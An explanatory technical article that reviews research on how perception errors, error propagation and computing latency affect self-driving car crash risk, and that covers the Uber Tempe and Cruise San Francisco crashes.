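The index m is the kind of driving, such as motorway or city, and p(m) is its share of driving time. The index i is a range of speeds, and p(i | m) is the share of driving time of kind m that the car spends in that range.

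Oboril and colleagues count only safety-relevant errors. They judge distance errors against the minimum following distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the formal driving rules that Mobileye introduced in 2017. A type II error counts if the reported distance is above this minimum while the real distance is below it. They treat the reported distance to a missed car as infinite. They leave out planning errors, reasoning that a car that follows RSS is safe as long as its perception is right.

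They applied the model to misses that occur while a car follows another on German motorways. They took the dangerous situations from HighD, a dataset of 150 hours of drone recordings of traffic. A situation counted as dangerous if the car ahead was slowing down, or if the cars could collide within five seconds with the one behind accelerating at 2 m/s².

| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
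|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

About one severe miss in five would therefore lead to a collision, where "severe" means that the collision could seriously injure or kill someone. The paper's text gives the overall factor as 0.176, but that is the value for the middle speed range alone. Its requirements for perception use the correct 0.199. For an MTBF of 10⁶ hours,

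10⁻⁶ per hour ÷ 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour

or one severe miss in 200,000 hours. From German accident statistics, Oboril and colleagues estimate that human drivers on motorways go 1.3 × 10⁵ hours between severe accidents. To match them, a car could have one severe miss in about 26,000 hours. Compared with a limit of 3 × 10⁻¹² errors per cycle, this at least describes an event that engineers can recognise and investigate. But harmless traffic relaxes the requirement only by a factor of five, so perception still has to be nearly as reliable as the car.

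This calculation leaves out ghosts because they would rarely cause a severe collision in the recorded traffic. A one-second ghost at 130 km/h would cause one only if the car behind were following at less than 20 m. Leaving them out is reasonable for short ghosts, but a ghost lasting many seconds could stop the car in a motorway lane.

### One lidar detector, 25 minutes

Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction, from a real detector to an MTBF. They tested PointPillars on 25,200 frames of the Lyft recordings, which cover 1.4 hours. It had three severe misses, with a total length of 17 frames. The paper gives the resulting rate as 12.1 errors per second, but 17 frames in 1.4 hours is 12.1 per hour. Taken literally, the printed rate would mean a collision every 0.4 seconds. The correct one gives

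12.1 per hour × 0.199 ≈ 2.4 collisions per hour

and so an MTBF of about 0.4 hours, or 25 minutes, which is the figure that the paper reports. The slip is only in the unit.

The detector's rate of severe misses is more than two million times the rate required for an MTBF of 10⁶ hours. PointPillars is an academic detector that finds about 90% of objects, and it worked here with lidar but no cameras, radar or tracker, so this result is not an estimate for any car on sale or in robotaxi service. The Lyft recordings don't contain the speeds of other vehicles in enough detail, so Oboril and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the car ahead stands still and the self-driving car travels at the speed limit. They combined these misses with motorway traffic because they could find no large public set of motorway sensor data.

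The worst-case assumption is also the reason for the factor of 0.199. Some misses are severe only at the assumed speeds, so their count has to be discounted to reflect how rarely real traffic is dangerous. If a company counted severe misses using real speeds, its count would already exclude most harmless situations, and multiplying by 0.199 would discount them twice.

### Do errors avoid dangerous moments?

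Multiplying an error rate by a probability of danger is correct only if errors are as frequent in dangerous situations as in harmless ones. Oboril and colleagues state that errors and danger can be considered independent, but they don't test this, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Popov and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the Oboril paper, concede in their 2022 hazard paper that a hazardous environment may be especially hard for perception. Spray from a lorry, for instance, both hides the road and lengthens braking distances.

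An exact version of the formula uses the error rate during dangerous situations instead of the average rate. Suppose a car has 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour on average, but all of them happen in the dangerous fifth of its driving. Every miss then causes a collision, so the collision rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour instead of the 10⁻⁶ expected if misses were spread evenly over all driving. A link between errors and danger can therefore raise the collision rate on the motorway at most fivefold.

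The rarer the danger, the more the simple formula can underestimate the collision rate. Suppose people crossing an unlit road account for 0.1% of driving time. The formula assumes that perception errors are independent of these encounters, so it divides the error rate by a thousand. If perception misses people mainly on unlit roads, the true collision rate could be up to a thousand times the estimate.

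The result also depends on human behaviour, because the recordings are of human drivers. A self-driving car that kept larger gaps would be in dangerous situations less often and could meet the same target with poorer perception. One that braked more abruptly than people do might create new dangers. The HighD recordings were not enough even for human traffic, since the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each additional file.

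Oboril and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness, which is that they count every frame as a new situation. In their example, one miss that lasts 500 frames counts the same as a hundred misses of 5 frames each, although the consequences are different. For PointPillars, counting the three misses as three events instead of 17 gives 2.1 severe misses per hour and an MTBF of 2.3 hours. With only three events, the 95% confidence interval for the MTBF runs from about 0.8 to 11 hours, if misses occur at random. Even the upper end is about ten thousand times shorter than the human figure.

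Counting events also has a drawback, because it ignores how long each miss lasts, and a longer miss is more likely to overlap with a hazard. Popov and colleagues found that at 100–130 km/h the average gap between hazards in the HighD data was 18 seconds, and their fit implies that hazards last about 4 seconds. The chance of being in a hazard at a random moment is therefore about 19%. If hazards begin at random, a ten-second miss has about a 53% chance of overlapping with at least one. An accurate estimate would have to account for how long misses and hazards last and whether they tend to occur together.

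### Counting per hazard

Popov and colleagues built both lengths into their 2022 model. The simulated car moves at random between normal driving and hazards. When a hazard appears, perception either detects it at once or misses it for a while. A missed hazard may cause an accident, disappear by itself, or be detected late, in which case an accident may still follow. In some runs, the safety monitors, which are checks meant to keep the car's planned actions safe, can also fail and allow an accident even though the car detected the hazard in time.

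If each hazard lasts 4 seconds and the gap between hazards is 18 seconds, the car meets about 160 hazards an hour. That is about 1.5 million in 9,100 hours, the period for which Popov and colleagues calculated the probability of an accident. To achieve an MTBF of 10⁶ hours, no more than about 6 hazards in a billion could end in an accident.

The model's main results follow from the number of hazards and a few assumed values. Popov and colleagues assumed that perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000, a hundredth of the 1% rate they cite from earlier work. They also assumed that an overlooked hazard causes an accident about once in 9,000 cases. Multiplying these rates gives about 1 accident in 90 million hazards, or an almost 2% probability of an accident in 9,100 hours. If instead the monitors fail for 1 in a million of the hazards that the car has detected, the probability rises to about 80%.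 Monitor failures have a much larger effect because their assumed rate per hazard is about 90 times the rate of accidents from overlooked hazards.

The model assigns a fixed probability that an overlooked hazard ends in an accident, whether the miss has lasted one second or three. Average miss durations of 0.8 to 3.2 seconds therefore gave indistinguishable curves. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a keynote talk (Popov, 2026), lists this among the less obvious findings, but it follows from the fixed probability. That assumption is unrealistic for a car closing on a stopped vehicle, where a longer miss makes an accident more likely.

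The durations may also be too short. Popov and colleagues converted 20 frames into 0.8 seconds, which matches the HighD cameras' rate of 25 frames a second. But the misses came from the Lyft recordings, which contain 25,200 frames over 1.4 hours, or 5 frames a second. At that rate, 20 frames last 4 seconds and 80 frames last 16 seconds.

### Hazards at intersections

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), by the same five authors, extends this to different road conditions. Its model has eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, fast or slow, and braking or not. "Fast" means above 15 m/s (54 km/h), where serious injuries become likely in a collision between cars. The model uses braking at 2 m/s² or more to represent a hazard. Accidents can happen only in the four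 braking states, and they are serious if the car is fast and minor if it is slow.

The model takes the frequency of each change of state from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads with complex intersections, at up to 80 km/h. The recordings belong to a company and are not public. Of the 56 possible changes of state, 7 never occurred and 4 occurred at most four times. The model assumes that the time spent in each state follows an exponential distribution, which Popov calls a convenience because it allows fast exact solutions. This assumption implies that a hazard that has lasted ten seconds is as likely to end in the next second as one that has just begun. In the 2022 data, which include more than 16,000 hazards, neither the exponential distribution nor the others the group tried fitted well.

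Nobody has measured how often the car's own functions fail in these states, so Popov and colleagues assumed values and varied them. Their "driving policy" includes planning and the safety monitors. The table gives the main assumptions and the resulting probabilities of an accident within 9,100 hours when failures can occur in all braking states.

| What can fail | Hazards that perception overlooks | Policy failure rate after timely detection | Serious accident | Minor accident |
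|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 10⁻³ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Policy | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | just over 0.02 |
| Both | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| Both, with a better policy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Popov and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that safety is very sensitive to the driving policy. They describe the policy's effect as two orders of magnitude greater than the effect of the worst perception failures, but their figures differ by a factor of 12 to 17. The two inputs are also not comparable, because one is a probability each time a hazard appears and the other is a rate over time. The totals fit a rate per hour of braking if the car brakes for about a third of the 9,100 hours.

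A final set of ten experiments varied all the parameters together. The results did not visibly change with the fraction of hazards that perception missed (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴) or the policy's failure rate after a late detection (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³). Only the policy's failure rate after a timely detection mattered, and the curves fell into two groups according to whether that rate was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵.

The assumed values make this outcome almost unavoidable. Popov and colleagues set the probability of an accident while a hazard is still overlooked to zero, so perception errors could do harm only through the policy's higher failure rate after a late detection. In the experiment least favourable to perception, that rate was 10⁻³ and applied to 1 hazard in 10,000, which gives a product of 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for hazards detected in time. If the car spends about as long in each condition, perception contributes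 about 1% of the risk. At the 1% rate of overlooked hazards that the 2022 paper cites, the two contributions would be equal.

In the last row of the table, by contrast, perception contributed more risk than the policy. There, the probability of an accident while a hazard is overlooked was 10⁻⁵ instead of zero, and the total probability of an accident, serious or minor, was 0.016. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, the policy alone would account for only about 0.003, a tenth of its contribution at 10⁻⁵. Overlooked hazards must therefore have caused about four-fifths of the risk.

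One in 100,000 is a very favourable assumption for situations in which a human driver braked firmly. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's dominance depends on the values they chose, and the calculation shows how strongly. Oboril and colleagues instead set planning errors to zero. The two papers share two authors but differ on which part of the car matters most, mainly because each sets a different error to zero. Still, the intersection model gives a good reason to demand an extremely reliable policy, because the policy has to respond correctly to every hazard, while perception errors add risk only at the few hazards that the car overlooks.

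The model's comparisons between road conditions are more reliable. They depend less on assumed failure rates, because the recordings determine how often each kind of hazard occurs. When the model used the same probability of missing a hazard everywhere, misses in fast driving did more harm between intersections than at them, while misses in slow driving did more harm at intersections. Popov and colleagues suggest that developers first improve perception for fast driving on open roads. But a robotaxi that stays in a city centre would meet a different mix of hazards and might need the opposite priority.

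Popov (2024), in *AV IntersectionModels*, made the model files public, so others can replace the assumed values. The most important value to measure is the share of overlooked hazards that end in an accident. Popov and colleagues propose measuring it by counting hazards that did and did not lead to accidents, and see no difficulty in principle. But they note that by the time a fleet has driven enough for such counts to be precise, its accident record would give a more precise estimate of its failure rate than the model could. They consider the model useful earlier in development, when engineers have to decide how much unreliability to allow in each part of the car.

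## What happens to a perception error on its way to the steering?

Researchers can't easily measure how many perception errors end in an accident on the road, but they can follow errors through the later stages in recordings and simulations. Some errors grow, so that a half-metre error in a reported position becomes an error of several metres in a forecast. Most have no effect because the car would have done the same thing anyway. Others injured or killed people in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, and investigators have documented both crashes in detail.

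### Forecasts from real detections

Researchers usually train and test prediction networks on hand-corrected tracks, which are lists of each object's past positions. In a car, the tracks come from a detector and a tracker, and they contain missed objects, false detections and shifted positions. *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters on the nuScenes dataset. Two prediction networks trained on hand-corrected tracks, LaPred and AgentFormer, were given tracks that UniAD had produced from camera images.

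The main score extends average precision to forecasts. A forecast counts as correct only if the object's reported current position is within 2 m of its true position and the best of five forecast paths ends within 4 m of the true endpoint. Missed objects and false detections lower the score. With UniAD's tracks, LaPred's score fell from 0.588 to 0.123 and AgentFormer's from 0.388 to 0.069.

The damage was much smaller for the objects that UniAD did find. LaPred's average error at the end of the forecast rose by about half, from 3.2 m to 4.7 m, while its overall score fell by almost 80%, so most of the fall in score probably comes from missing and invented objects. The camera-based trackers in the study missed about two-thirds of the roughly 10,300 object positions, and a prediction model cannot forecast the path of a car that the tracker missed. When Xu and colleagues gave an ordinary tracker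 the true positions, so that it only had to link them, LaPred's score barely changed, from 0.757 to 0.730.

Faulty maps also hurt AgentFormer, whose score fell from 0.388 to 0.057 with an empty map and to 0.028 with a map that a network had drawn from camera images. The network's map was worse than an empty one, presumably because AgentFormer had been trained on clean maps and treated every line as correct. Retraining on the network's maps brought the score back to 0.341. Retraining on faulty tracks did not easily restore performance, probably because so many objects are missing from them.

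These detectors used only cameras and date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures don't describe a current robotaxi. But they show that a forecasting score from hand-corrected tracks can be several times too good. Two years later, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* still listed a benchmark with realistic, noisy inputs among the field's needs.

### From half a metre to six

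Forecasts amplify errors because prediction has to work out an object's speed from its positions. Suppose a reported position is wrong by e metres, while the one before it, Δt seconds earlier, was right. The calculated speed is then wrong by e/Δt. If prediction extends that speed T seconds into the future, the forecast is wrong by about

e × T/Δt

nuScenes has two labelled images a second, and the usual forecast covers six seconds. An error of 0.5 m then becomes a speed error of 1 m/s and a forecast error of 6 m. Averaging over more images weakens the effect, but it also delays the response when a car really does brake.

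An identity switch is worse. It happens when the tracker continues one car's track with the positions of another car close by. If the cars are in adjacent lanes 3.5 m apart, the first car seems to move sideways at 7 m/s, and a simple extrapolation puts it 42 m to the side after six seconds.

Weng, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *MTP*, measured how much tracking errors harm forecasts by comparing forecasts from the affected objects' true tracks with forecasts from the tracker's output. The errors included identity switches and broken tracks, where the tracker loses an object or follows it badly. They used nuScenes and KITTI, an older public dataset.

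| Tracking error | Cases | Forecast error with true tracks | Forecast error with the tracker's tracks | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, identity switch | 33 | 0.10 m | 2.82 m | 28 |
| KITTI, broken track | 330 | 0.18 m | 1.62 m | 9 |
| nuScenes, identity switch | 4,160 | 0.47 m | 8.35 m | 18 |
| nuScenes, broken track | 3,365 | 0.62 m | 14.52 m | 23 |

The errors are averages over the whole forecast, which covers one second on KITTI and six on nuScenes. They are also lower than the error of a typical forecast, because the prediction network made 10 or 20 forecasts for each object and only the best one counted.

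Xu and colleagues found that tracking did little harm, which seems to contradict this result. But they averaged over all objects, and their tracker, which was given true positions, made only 165 identity switches. Weng and colleagues looked only at the affected objects, and their tracker used a detector's output. Tracking errors appear to be rare when detection is good but severe when they occur.

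In the nuScenes test, about 200 of the affected objects were within 5 m of the car during 0.83 hours of driving, or about one every 15 seconds. Planning has little room for mistakes at that distance. Weng and colleagues did not test how many of these errors would have changed the car's path.

One remedy is to keep several possible sets of tracks and forecast from all of them. This reduced the forecast error by up to 34% overall and by about 70% in the difficult cases. A 70% cut would still leave 2.5 m of the 8.35 m error in the table, five times the error with true tracks. *Whose Track Is It Anyway?* (Weng et al., 2022) replaces fixed tracks with a network that receives the detections and estimates of how well they match each other. Its error was up to 88.6% lower in cases with tracking errors.

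Most identity switches can also be prevented. *Immortal Tracker* (2021) found that almost all of them happen because the tracker drops an object too early, then starts a new track when the object reappears. Continuing the old track with a simple motion estimate reduced the switches by 96%, but a car that has really left may then stay on the list of tracked objects.

### Passing on the doubt

Perception usually outputs a single label for each object, even when the network gave two labels similar probabilities. The prediction stage then has no information that the label was a close call. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to pass on the probabilities, such as 60% cyclist and 40% pedestrian. It compared HAICU, a prediction network that accepts class probabilities as an input, with Trajectron++,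 which has nearly the same design but does not accept them. A third method assumed that every object keeps its current speed and direction.

All three fed into the same planner, which keeps the car out of the areas where other vehicles will probably be. The tests ran in closed loop in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic, so a bad swerve changed the situation the planner had to handle next.

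| Prediction method | Error at the end of an 8-second forecast | Penalty for misplaced probability | Driving score, 3-second forecasts | Driving score, 8-second forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 12.4 m | 1.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ | 10.2 m | 3.29 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Constant speed | 9.1 m | 1,720 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The penalty, the negative log-likelihood, is high when a vehicle ends up somewhere the forecast had given a very low probability. HAICU had the largest position error but produced the best driving. Shah and colleagues conclude that a realistic spread of probabilities matters more to such a planner than an accurate best guess.

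Their table only partly supports this. The constant-speed method had by far the worst penalty, yet it drove better than Trajectron++. HAICU's lead of 0.07 over constant speed could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of 0.04, but its lead of 0.24 over Trajectron++ is too large for chance to explain.

Trajectron++ may have done badly partly because its forecasts were too vague. Judging by the published entropy values, they covered an area about six times as large as HAICU's, which leaves the planner less free road. But when Shah and colleagues shrank the areas to a quarter of their size, the Trajectron++ score rose only from 0.56 to 0.58, so many of the areas were probably in the wrong place as well. HAICU's forecasts were also somewhat too vague, and shrinking its areas to a third of their size raised its score from 0.73 to 0.77.

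The study's main question remains partly open because nuPlan contains no class probabilities, so HAICU had none to use during the driving tests. Any advantage came from training with them on other recordings.

### Why most errors leave the plan unchanged

A planner chooses among a limited number of actions, and a perception error matters only if it changes how those actions compare. Li and Yang (2023) used this idea to measure perception quality in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*.

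In Li and Yang's example, a car 2 m wide is driving along the middle of a road with a traffic cone ahead. Driving on carries a penalty of 10 points if the cone is within 1 m of the centre line and no penalty otherwise. Braking hard always carries a penalty of 5 points. The cone is actually between 2 and 3 m left of the centre line, so the car should drive on. They calculate the case in which perception places the cone 2 m too far to the right. The other rows below use the same penalties.

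| Perception error | Reported distance from centre | Expected cost of driving on | Cost of braking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–3 m | 0 | 5 | Drive on |
| 1 m | 1–2 m | 0 | 5 | Drive on |
| 1.5 m | 0.5–1.5 m | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 2 m | 0–1 m | 10 | 5 | Brake hard |

A 1 m error has no effect, but a 2 m error causes an emergency stop for a roadside cone. Li and Yang call the part of an error that changes the comparison "planning-critical" and the rest "planning-invariant".

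To score an error, they take the action a\* that would be best if perception were right and compare it with each alternative a. EU is the expected utility, which is the negative of the expected cost in this example:

Δ(a) = [EU(a\*) − EU(a)] with the reported objects − [EU(a\*) − EU(a)] with the true objects

The score, called TIP, is the lowest value of Δ over all the alternatives. It is (−10 + 5) − (0 + 5) = −10 for the 2 m error, −5 for the 1.5 m error and 0 for the 1 m error. TIP therefore also detects errors that use up the margin between two actions without changing the decision.

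An older measure, PKL, compares the path a planner would choose given the true objects with the path it would choose given the reported ones. Li and Yang object that the size of the change is a poor measure of the harm. A wide detour around a cone that isn't there changes the path a lot but only delays the car by a few seconds, whereas a slight shift to the right can make the car hit a real cone.

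### What detection scores rank differently

Li and Yang also removed a stationary vehicle from the list of objects detected by a car travelling at 14 m/s. The car's planner was designed to favour gentle braking, so the car needed about 30 m to stop. The nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, speed and other properties, penalized a miss in front of the car and one behind it equally. TIP did not penalize the miss behind. For misses in front, it gave a larger penalty at 30 m than at 20 or 25 m, because the car could just have stopped within 30 m but would have hit the vehicle at the shorter distances even with perfect perception.

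That ranking is reasonable only if all collisions are about equally bad. Braking over the last 20 m would still have cut the speed from 14 m/s to between 6 and 9 m/s, depending on how quickly the brakes took hold, making the crash less severe for people in both vehicles. TIP reflects whatever values the designers gave the planner, including bad ones. Li and Yang themselves warn against comparing scores from different planners.

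The choice of measure can affect which version of a network a company puts in its cars. Li and Yang trained a lidar detector for 15 rounds. NDS tended to rise until the end, but neither TIP nor PKL improved much after the seventh round. This is probably because the later rounds kept improving detection of distant objects, which are numerous but seldom affect the next few seconds of driving. But when they compared three finished detectors, the ranking was the same under TIP and NDS.

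Ten human drivers then judged 258 pairs of scenes in which TIP disagreed with another measure about which error was worse. The drivers sided with TIP in 82% of its disagreements with NDS, but in only 61% of those with PKL. The test covers only disputed cases, and it measures what people find alarming, which may differ from what causes crashes.

*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) showed in simulation that perception can score very highly on standard measures and still make a planner fail. This can happen because missing one car for two seconds in a 20-second scene with 20 cars removes only 0.5% of the correct detections, even if that car is directly ahead. The dangerous errors found in the study were isolated, meaning that slightly different errors were mostly harmless, so random testing would seldom find them.

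### Which stage causes the collision?

Simulators let researchers disturb one stage and leave the others alone. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this with Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They took 100 scenarios that Pylot normally completed without trouble, added random noise to the output of a single stage, and ran each experiment three times.

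| Disturbed output | Noise limits | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: size or position of objects | 10%, 20%, 50% | 3%, 6%, 19% |
| Prediction: points on forecast paths | 0.1 m, 0.5 m, 1 m | 1%, 17%, 45% |
| Planning: points on the car's own path | 0.1 m, 0.2 m, 0.5 m | 3%, 15%, 31% |

Pylot handled most of the smaller disturbances. Perception noise is given as a percentage and noise in the other stages in metres, which makes them hard to compare, but prediction and planning were both tested with noise of 0.5 m. At that level, noise in planning caused almost twice as many failures as noise in prediction, which makes sense because fewer stages remain after planning to absorb it. Random noise is a mild test because its errors partly cancel out, whereas a real detector may place a car too far to the left for several seconds.

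Wang and colleagues then looked at collisions found by two existing test programs, which vary the traffic until the car crashes. They attributed a collision to a stage only if that stage alone had an error above a set threshold in the last half second before impact. By this rule, 47 of the 98 collisions from one program and 190 of the 265 from the other could not be attributed to a single stage. In most of these, several stages had gone wrong together.

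MoDitector searches for collisions in which one chosen stage fails while the others work. On average over three repetitions, it found 75 such collisions for prediction, 72 for planning, 55 for perception and 14 for control. The best of the other search programs found between 7 and 34 per stage. In a typical perception case, the driving system Pylot was turning left and placed the other cars too far to one side, so its planner kept accelerating into a gap that did not exist. In a prediction case, Pylot expected a car to stay in its lane when that car was cutting in.

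These counts don't mean that prediction causes more real crashes than perception, because MoDitector searched for each kind of error separately and the counts depend on the thresholds and on one research system.

Wang and colleagues checked the diagnoses by rerunning the collisions with the faulty output replaced by the correct one. This prevented 89% of the collisions blamed on perception and 89% of those blamed on prediction. In the rest, the later stages crashed the car even with the correct information. The replacement prevented 100% of the collisions blamed on planning and control, but the "correct" output in those cases was to brake at once, so the result is weak evidence for the diagnosis.

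### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Uber's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s). Braking at 7 m/s², the car needed 28 m to stop, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds at that speed, so it could have started braking about four seconds after detecting her and still stopped in time.

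Perception kept changing its mind about what she was.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
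| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The changing label was dangerous because Uber's prediction software stopped using an object's earlier positions each time its label changed. Otherwise the changes might not have been dangerous, since a car should avoid a bicycle and an unknown object alike. Herzberg crossed almost 8 m of road at a normal walking pace in those 5.6 seconds, but the software kept discarding the earlier positions that showed she was crossing. Uber's engineers also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

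The forecasts passed to the planner did not at first call for braking. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner's output was a path around her. At 1.2 seconds, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber was worried about hard braking for false detections, so it had designed the software to suppress any reaction for one second after detecting an emergency while it checked the hazard. The car covered about 19 m in that second. Full braking at 1.2 seconds could no longer have prevented the impact by itself, but it could have reduced the speed from 39 mph to roughly 17 mph. Instead, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

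MoDitector's half-second rule would probably attribute this crash entirely to planning, because by then the label was nearly right and the forecast correctly put her in the car's path. The error that used up the available time had occurred several seconds earlier.

The software had no safeguard to preserve an object's motion history when its label changed. An independent emergency brake could also have helped, but Uber's installation switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted one while the self-driving software was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the brake active. The brake prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The last safeguard was the human operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber later changed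 the software to keep the motion history and removed the one-second delay.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise lost its California permits because of a crash in which the driving software made its decisive error after the first impact. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then drove on for about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath.

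Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the software misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. It had also lost track of the pedestrian. The software briefly detected her legs, which were still visible in one camera, but neither classified nor tracked them.

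The planner followed its rules, which required the car to pull out of traffic after a side impact so that it didn't block the road. This was the correct manoeuvre given the available information, so even a perfect planner would have made the same mistake. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

The robotaxi had no rule to stay where it was until it had established that nobody was underneath or close by. By Li and Yang's way of comparing actions, if dragging a person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is under it exceeds 1 in 100,000. The single label "side impact" does not include that probability. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that they would remain stationary after this kind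 of collision.

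## What do real-time deadlines add to the problem?

In Tempe, Uber's software forecast the danger correctly only when it was too late to stop. Computing time can also make a correct answer useless. While the computer processes an image, the car and other road users keep moving. At 30 m/s, the car travels 3 m during a delay of 0.1 seconds, so the list of objects is already out of date when it reaches the planner. Engineers therefore set a deadline for each cycle and count a late answer as a failure even if it is right.

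### From camera exposure to brakes

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, published a latency budget for commercial driverless pods and shuttles limited to 20 mph. Latency is the time between an event and the response to it. To stop before an object at distance D, a vehicle at speed v with deceleration a must satisfy

v × (T₁ + T₂ + T₃) + v²/(2a) ≤ D

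T₁ is the computing time, including the time to take and prepare the images, T₂ is the time to send the command to the brakes, and T₃ is the time before the brakes begin to act. The table shows the average times for the pods, with the distance covered at their typical speed and at motorway speed.

| Step | Time | Distance at 5.6 m/s | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking and preparing images | about 80 ms | 0.4 m | 2.4 m |
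| Perception | about 80 ms | 0.4 m | 2.4 m |
| Planning | about 2 ms | 0.01 m | 0.1 m |
| Sending the command | 1 ms | 0.01 m | 0.03 m |
| Brakes begin to act | 19 ms | 0.1 m | 0.6 m |
| Total | 184 ms | 1.0 m | 5.5 m |

The pods need 4 m to brake, and with the average computing time of 164 ms they can avoid an object 5 m away. In the slowest cycle, computing took 740 ms, which increased the necessary distance to 8.3 m. On a motorway, the same slow cycle would lengthen an emergency stop at 30 m/s from 45 m to 68 m.

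The time budget starts when the camera takes an image, but a pedestrian may step out just afterwards. At ten images a second, the next image can be almost 100 ms away, and a car at 30 m/s travels almost 3 m in that time. The pods can issue ten commands a second, although each takes 164 ms to compute, because the stages work on successive images at the same time. This technique, called pipelining, increases the number of commands per second, but each command is still based on an image at least 164 ms old.

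A common limit for computing time is 100 ms. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived it from human reaction times in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*. Drivers take about 600 ms to react to something they expect and 850 ms to react to something unexpected, while the fastest human actions take 100 to 150 ms. They reasoned that a self-driving car should be faster than all of these and should also update its picture of the traffic at least every 100 ms. *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software* (2024) still describes 100 ms as typically acceptable. The limit is a sensible convention, but nobody derived it from a target crash rate.

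### Average, tail and worst case

Average latency can hide dangerous delays, so Lin and colleagues proposed judging a system by its tail latency, such as the time it exceeds in only 1 of 10,000 cycles (the 99.99th percentile). On an ordinary processor, their localisation software took 41 ms on average but 294 ms at the 99.99th percentile. A car that ran localisation on that processor and used fast graphics processors (GPUs) for detection and tracking would have met the 100 ms limit on average but not at the 99.99th percentile.

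Specialised hardware cut the tail latency of the whole system from 9.1 seconds to 16 ms. The argument for measuring tail latency still holds, but that result is now mainly of historical interest because the networks were small by today's standards and some of the chip figures came from simulation or extrapolation.

The worst case is the longest time a computation could take. For a deep network on a shared processor, engineers usually know only the longest time they have observed. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022) report in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* that LaneNet, a lane-detection network, took 82 ms on average and less than 160 ms in over 95% of runs, but 340 ms in the longest run. A scheduler that always reserved even the 340 ms observed would waste more than half of that time in almost every cycle.

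Running times vary partly because scenes contain different numbers of objects. Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes possible objects and then examines each proposal, took different times in city and residential scenes. YOLOv3, which detects objects in a single pass, was largely unaffected by the scene. But even with identical input, YOLOv3's times varied by 57 ms around a mean of 173 ms.

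Programs on the same chip also compete for memory and computing units. When Yu and colleagues ran localisation and scene understanding on one GPU, localisation took 31 ms and scene understanding took 120 ms. Moving localisation to a separate chip cut these times to 24 ms and 77 ms.

Heat makes deadlines harder to meet because processors lower their clock speed to avoid overheating. Lin and colleagues put the temperature outside the passenger cabin at up to 105°C, while a typical processor tolerates only 75°C. Inside the cabin, a 1 kW computer would raise the temperature by 10°C a minute without extra cooling. Liu and colleagues fixed the clock speed for their tests, so their figures don't include this slowdown.

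### Missed deadlines per hour

A computer that runs 36,000 cycles an hour and meets its deadline in 99.99% of them still misses it 3.6 times an hour. If each of four stages has its own time budget and meets it equally often, the stages together overrun about 14 times an hour.

| Share of cycles on time | Misses per hour, one deadline | Cycles per hour with an overrun, four independent stages |
|---|---|---|
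| 99% | 360 | 1,420 |
| 99.9% | 36 | 144 |
| 99.99% | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| 99.9999% | 0.036 | 0.14 |

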